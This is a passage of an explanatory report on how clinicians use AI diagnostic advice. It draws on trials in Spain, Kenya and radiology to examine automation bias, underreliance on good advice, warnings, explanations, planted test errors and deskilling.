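### Which doctors gain the most?

In unadjusted results from the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their answers in 75% of consultations with the real-time tool and 65% of those without it. Consultations with the tool took about 35 seconds longer.

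The tool's correct suggestions helped. When its main suggestion was right, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) where the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 47 of 73 (64%) where the doctor could not. But in the other 16 consultations where the right answer was on the screen, the doctor put a different diagnosis first.

The tool raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for the quarter of doctors who did worst without it, but made no clear difference for the quarter who did best. As with the hard and easy cases, chance probably exaggerates the contrast, because the study used the same unaided consultations to rank the doctors and to measure their gains. Still, the pattern fits Everett and colleagues' finding that the model mainly reduced the number of very low scores.

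The doctors with the tool were not significantly more or less accurate than the tool alone, but the study was far too small to show whether one did better. The doctors' odds of being right could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the tool's.

### When could a pair beat both?

Some researchers expect clinicians and AI together to outperform either alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that AI is good at recognizing patterns and clinicians are good at judging context, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

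A doctor and a model can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and the model in 87. If the doctor is never right when the model is wrong, she can't improve on the model's 87. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right in about 97 cases, so together they could get up to 10 more right than the model alone.

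Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and a model is right in 87. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the doctor is right in about 10 cases and only the model is right in about 22. The doctor will get 75 right if she always keeps her own answer and 87 if she always accepts the model's. To do better than the model, she has to know when to overrule it. She must be right more often than the model in the cases where she overrules it, which gets harder as models improve.

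In the Spanish simulation, doctors and the tool often made the same mistakes independently, which leaves less for either to correct.

There is some evidence that clinicians can improve a model's diagnoses. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which models ranked possible diagnoses for complex cases better after receiving the pooled opinions of several clinicians. But a patient normally sees one doctor, whose opinion is less reliable than a group's.

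### Real consultations in Nairobi

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have about three years of training instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's entries during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for moderate concerns. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then leave the decision unchanged.

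Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. About half of the clinicians at each clinic had an AI decision support tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it reviewed a sample of 5,666 records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits.

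But patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

The reviewers also judged only from the written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care. When two reviewers read the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyze it.

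Chance tends to play a larger role when the outcome is rare, as a randomized trial in the same network showed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

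Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

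Family physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when clinicians had the tool. These ratings are somewhat weaker evidence of better care than Agweyu and colleagues consider them, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. The tool made no significant difference to several decisions, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics or started treatment for high blood pressure. But it reduced average spending on antibiotics by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

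The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths in the trial to the tool. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Neither Kenyan study tested the model alone. AI Consult could not have worked without a clinician to question and examine the patient and type in the findings.

### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The Kenyan trial also shows that clinicians can leave much good advice unused. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (92%). They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23%).

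Clinicians would have been right to ignore some of the alerts, but they ignored at least 150 that the physicians rated as safe and appropriate. That minimum assumes they also ignored all 82 alerts that the physicians did not rate this way. This underreliance was common. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses involved ignoring some or all of the advice.

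The physicians rated the advice, not whether the clinician's original decision was wrong, so these figures don't measure relative AI reliance. A recommendation can also be safe and appropriate in principle but impractical for a patient who can't pay for another test.

Clinicians who didn't act on an alert did not necessarily distrust the model. Korom and colleagues found that by the time an alert appeared, a clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Some clinicians wrote their notes late, after the patient had collected the medicine. The tool was also slow at first.

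In the early weeks of that study, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, so the tool was having little effect. Penda then made it faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% in the main study period that followed.

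The coaching seems to have worked, but a clinician's rate improves when she accepts an alert, whether or not the alert is correct. A clinic that rewards agreement with a model that is usually right may therefore replace underreliance with automation bias.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Radiologists have also made too little use of AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to judge images with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability that a patient had a particular condition. The system was not a language model. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, report that the study included 227 radiologists and that the AI was better than 78% of them at separating patients with a condition from those without it.

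The predictions still did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of their own observations. This second mistake makes a radiologist too confident when the same shadow has influenced both her judgment and the AI's prediction. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same findings.

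*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after getting AI advice, also found that participants gave the advice too little weight. They held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

This neglect may fade with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

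The radiologists may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it closely. The rejection rate would fall in either case. Follow-up scans give only a hint about who was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the tool had not, radiologist and tool agreed that there was no clot in 54% of later scans within 30 days. The radiologist could have been wrong the first time, or treatment could have dissolved the clot.

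### Could clinicians and models divide the cases?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, developed the idea in a July 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. He told RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published the editorial, that the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence". Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes their proposal to give AI and radiologists separate tasks.

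A less drastic option is to show the AI's opinion only when it is likely to help. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Rajpurkar presented an approach that compares the clinician's confidence with the AI's. When the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, AI assistance reduced errors by 10 percentage points.

There is less evidence for dividing cases in ordinary consultations, where someone would have to sort them before knowing the diagnosis. The Spanish tool helped most with hard cases, but the researchers identified those afterward, from the results of doctors working without it. A clinic that wanted to use the tool only for hard cases couldn't identify them this way in new patients.

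A model's own confidence could help sort cases if it reliably tracked the risk of error. AMIE's confidence did not, because it rose during a chat whether or not AMIE was right. AI Consult's responses tracked errors better when Korom and colleagues compared the last one in each visit with the errors physicians later found in the record.

| Tool's last response | Records with a diagnostic error | Records with a treatment error |
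| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colors clearly separate riskier visits from safer ones, so they could help a clinic decide which records a senior doctor should review first. A green rating doesn't justify skipping review, because the physicians still found treatment errors in a third of the green cases. Some of these errors may have been matters of opinion, because the reviewers often disagreed. The tool was also checking a clinician's decisions in these visits rather than making its own.

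Dividing cases seems most promising for narrow tasks with a clear answer, like the automated screening for diabetic eye disease.

### Why a higher score doesn't settle who should decide

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) makes a blunt case against giving doctors the final say. It cites AMIE's results in simulated exams, the high diagnosis rates of OpenAI's o3 in complex cases, and an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that improved accuracy at lower cost. These results are impressive, and a doctor should have a good reason for overruling such a system. But the results come mostly from tests that leave out much of what happens in a clinic.

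GPT-4's score of 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues is the share of available points it earned, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Each case was worth 19 points. Doctors could earn 15 by listing three plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points and the next steps another 2. A doctor who reached the right diagnosis but wrote down little of her reasoning could score well below a model that wrote a complete answer. The model's lead of 16 percentage points over doctors working without it equals about 3 of the 19 points.

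Somebody had also already done much of the work by organizing the history, examination findings and test results into a summary. A written version of Helen's case would already include her swollen ankles. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not support using models for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

Performance can fall sharply when a model has to collect the information itself. Ramesh and colleagues describe CRAFT-MD, which tests models in simulated conversations with patients. It found a large gap between models' results on standard exam-style questions and their readiness for conversation. Bean's trial found a similar gap when members of the public used the models.

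Newer models are better at written cases, but the trials that pair models with clinicians tested older ones. Goh, Everett, Cusacovich and the two Kenyan teams all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In October 2026, Bokov and colleagues compared eight more recent models on 190 published cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on every part of the test. Another language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, did the scoring. No doctors used the models' reports to treat anyone, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would improve on the best model's second opinion or make it worse.

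Bokov and colleagues also point out that a second opinion can affect more than the diagnosis. It may reveal missing information, change the treatment or draw attention to a risk, and it isn't always possible to tell afterward which opinion was better. A doctor and a patient may agree on the illness and still have to decide whether a treatment is worth its side effects. A high score also doesn't determine who is accountable if the treatment goes wrong.

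Researchers have mostly compared doctors and models on the part of the job that suits models best. That doesn't show that care is safer when a doctor has the final say. A doctor can also miss Helen's ankles, and the Kenyan clinicians rejected a lot of good advice.

A fairer comparison would use real visits. In the 2025 Kenyan study, AI Consult also ran unseen during the control group's visits and recorded the alerts it would have given. Researchers could run a current model in the same way, have it take its own history and propose a full plan, and ask independent doctors to compare that plan with the clinician's. This would still not show how patients would have fared under the model's plan, because they would have received the clinician's. To learn that, researchers would have to let the model decide for some patients, starting with a task such as routine prescription renewals, where a mistake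 is usually easier to correct.

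## What helps clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

In a June 2026 trial, doctors reasoned better about written cases when a warning showed them how far to trust a model's advice. This is the most direct evidence for any remedy for automation bias from language models. The evidence for training, explanations and other remedies is weaker, and researchers do not yet seem to have shown that any of them works in ordinary care.

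### A traffic light for advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who also led the trial with 44 trained doctors. In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of each recommendation and a colored light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The group that saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

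According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. If only one model spots an error, its rating must be low to turn the light red. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% (an invented figure) and the other two models each gave a rating of 95%, the third would have to give less than 50%.

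Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the doctor gets wrong advice that their agreement makes look reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models all got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. That sample is small, but it suggests that using models from different companies doesn't eliminate shared mistakes.

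Models can also make the same error because they were given the same incomplete information. If nobody has typed in that Helen's ankles are swollen, all three may diagnose asthma with high confidence.

The light probably worked better in the trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 may have been rating advice it would never have generated. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes and would be more likely to rate them favorably.

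The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six vignettes, so it doesn't separate catching errors from accepting good advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the doctors did about 15 points better on those. But scores could also have risen because a reassuring light led some doctors to accept sound advice they would otherwise have rejected. The same doctors saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't show which one helped.

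A general warning may help somewhat by itself. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

### What the training trials can't show

Neither of Qazi's trials included untrained doctors, so the results can't show how much training helps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because it compared only trained doctors, with and without a model.

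A better trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that taught doctors to distrust everything would look like a success.

Training also takes time. The 20-hour course in the trial with 44 doctors would take each doctor half a working week, and new models may fail in ways the course didn't cover. Medical schools could start training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practiced with a chatbot in a custom web application. This kind of practice could let students experience being misled, but a classroom exercise can't show whether they will be more careful years later, when they have many patients waiting.

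### When explanations help

An explanation should give the doctor something to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for flaws in software, summarizes research finding that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise. A diagnosis is often almost as hard to check as to make. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify.

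The form of the explanation also matters. A 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

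| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five, with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

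The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The larger gain among radiologists who saw the reasoning probably came partly from better advice, since the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong.

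The result for the list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The comparison with step-by-step reasoning isn't exact, because the model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list but only four with the reasoning, and the extra cases may have been unusually misleading. But if the finding holds up, it conflicts with the US exemption for decision support, which treats a list of options as supporting a doctor's judgment and a single diagnosis as usually directing it.

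Sources can mislead in a similar way. In the CORA study, citations seemed to support a wrong answer. A tool could instead show the strongest evidence against its own suggestion. For Helen, that might be her swollen ankles, which asthma doesn't explain. The doctor would then have something specific to check, but only if someone had entered the swelling into the tool. Longer explanations also take more time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as long as the plain ones.

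### Making the doctor answer first

If Helen's doctor writes down "heart failure" before seeing the model's suggestion of asthma, the doctor has to notice the disagreement and decide what to do about it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide first. But *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites other work in which steps meant to make people think harder made automation bias worse.

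Studies of doctors and language models don't settle whether answering before seeing the model's opinion helps doctors catch its mistakes. All the doctors in the CORA study answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. Everett and colleagues compared showing the model's opinion before and after doctors gave their own, but the model gave too little wrong advice for a proper test.

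Answering before seeing the model's advice may also make good advice less effective. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software, which found that early suggestions improved accuracy but those that came after doctors had formed their own ideas made little difference.

The CORA study gives a rough idea of this trade-off. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and the model right, and in 48 the doctor was right and the model wrong. If a remedy made doctors one percentage point less likely to accept good advice, it would have to make them about 3.6 points more likely to resist bad advice to keep the number of correct answers the same. With a more accurate model, that gain would have to be even larger. A clinic might still accept a small loss of accuracy if the mistakes the remedy prevented were the dangerous ones.

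Writing an answer first takes time, and some doctors would probably type anything to get to the model's advice. But a clinic that collected honest first answers could measure how often its doctors changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

### Showing advice only when the doctor is unsure

A tool can also show its output only when it is likely to help, as in Rajpurkar's approach, which shows the output when the doctor is unsure and the AI's confidence is high. Ramesh and colleagues report a 10-point drop in errors with an image-reading system, but this result may not apply to a language model in a consultation.

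Selective display would spare doctors a lot of unnecessary advice, but it would not help a doctor who is confident and wrong. If the doctor is sure that Helen has asthma, the tool stays hidden even if it would have suggested heart failure. The method also needs a model whose confidence reflects its accuracy, and AMIE's did not.

The tool could instead interrupt only when its assessment strongly conflicts with the doctor's plan. Penda's red alerts in Kenya work roughly this way, but clinicians did not use much of the advice.

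### Planting test errors in routine work

A hospital could occasionally put a known mistake into a draft note or recommendation and record whether the clinician caught it. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The tests would measure how well clinicians check, and expecting errors might keep them alert.

No trial seems to have tested what helps clinicians catch a language model's mistakes in routine clinical work. The studies with planted errors all took place outside real care. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that language models make it easy to write realistic invented cases, so a hospital could test how its staff work with an AI system before using it on patients.

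Tests in real work would probably measure a department's performance more precisely than one doctor's. As an invented example, suppose a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, so that she sees about 45 planted errors in a working year. If she caught 36 of them (80%), her true rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. A department of 20 such doctors would have 900 tests, enough to estimate its average to within about three points. A hospital therefore probably shouldn't use the results to rank individual doctors.

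The main danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. The software would have to reveal the error before the note entered the record, and a fault in that step could put a false allergy into Helen's chart. Doctors would also spend time on mistakes that the hospital had invented. Researchers could reduce the wasted time by imitating errors that scribes make, such as the missing "no" in a drug history.

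### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

All these remedies assume that the clinician could have done the task without the model. The most discussed evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, and it involves software that marks possible growths on a video image, not language models.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The centers introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterward. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones (difference 6.0 percentage points,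 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. A fall of this size would matter to patients, since doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening program, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a heavier workload could have shortened that time.

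*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

Another figure from the Polish study is reason for caution. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. That drop was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that unaided performance had declined and the software made up for only part of the loss.

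Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
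| Later measurement without AI | While the centers used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish result would still matter to hospitals, because a system usually fails while doctors are in the habit of using it. However, Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time.

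In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive, which seems right. The study is also the only direct evidence of lost skill in Sánchez's review.

### Evidence on language models and skill

The closest evidence on language models comes mostly from people who were still learning a skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. Students who could ask it for anything scored 17% lower on later exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented most or all of the loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes another experiment in which access to AI left programmers with a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar set of software tools.

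*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on how people were using a model made them less likely to hand the whole task over to it. Such feedback may preserve learning, but helping people later do better unaided work than those who never used AI is a further challenge.

One randomized trial suggests that some physicians learn from working with a language model. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* reports that 87.5% of those with ChatGPT-3.5 completed an AI research project, compared with 25% of those without it. Two weeks later, 41% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project without a model, but the rest could not.

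None of this shows that language models make experienced doctors worse at diagnosis. Failing to learn a new skill is different from losing one practiced for 20 years. The risk is probably greater for trainees, who may never form the habit of working through a case alone.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods without the system and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that skills can shift harmlessly to other parts of the work as long as staff can still act when the software misleads them. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a radiation oncologist whose department used an AI planning system described making at least one treatment plan a week without it. Another participant said the system made the team 15%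 faster, so practice without it takes extra time.

### Time, false alarms and who pays

Most of these remedies take up clinicians' time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that, in the trial where 92 doctors planned treatment for written cases, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would need an extra 50 minutes. Checking can also cancel out the time a model saves. The scribe in Afshar and Baumann's trial saved clinicians about 20 minutes a day, but they would lose all of that if they spent an extra minute checking each of 20 notes.

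According to an editorial on the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure is likely to compound errors from automation bias. A remedy that works in a quiet 75-minute test may therefore fail in a clinic, where the easiest way to catch up is to skip checking the model's output.

Warnings can also cause alert fatigue. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones (invented figures). If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial of warnings, 83% of the red lights mark wrong advice. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, about 21% do. The light works equally well in both settings, but in the second a doctor who checks every red light will find nothing wrong about four times out of five, and she may start ignoring the warnings. Pedersen and colleagues note that false markings can also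 exhaust doctors during a colonoscopy.

A clinic could limit warnings to serious mistakes, such as recommending a dangerous drug or advising a patient to wait when they may need urgent care. It would miss more minor errors, but its doctors would have more reason to take each warning seriously.

Some ways of paying clinics make careful checking harder to sustain. The registration for the trial of warnings lists financial incentives that favor efficiency over thoroughness among the causes of automation bias. A clinic paid per visit loses income when its doctors slow down, but much of the benefit of catching an error goes to the patient and whoever would have paid for the extra treatment.

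When a model saves time, hospitals could set aside part of that time for checking the model's work, or insurers could pay for the checking directly. A hospital's contract could also require the supplier to pay for regular audits. The supplier would probably pass on some of the cost, but the hospital would know the price of checking before buying the tool.
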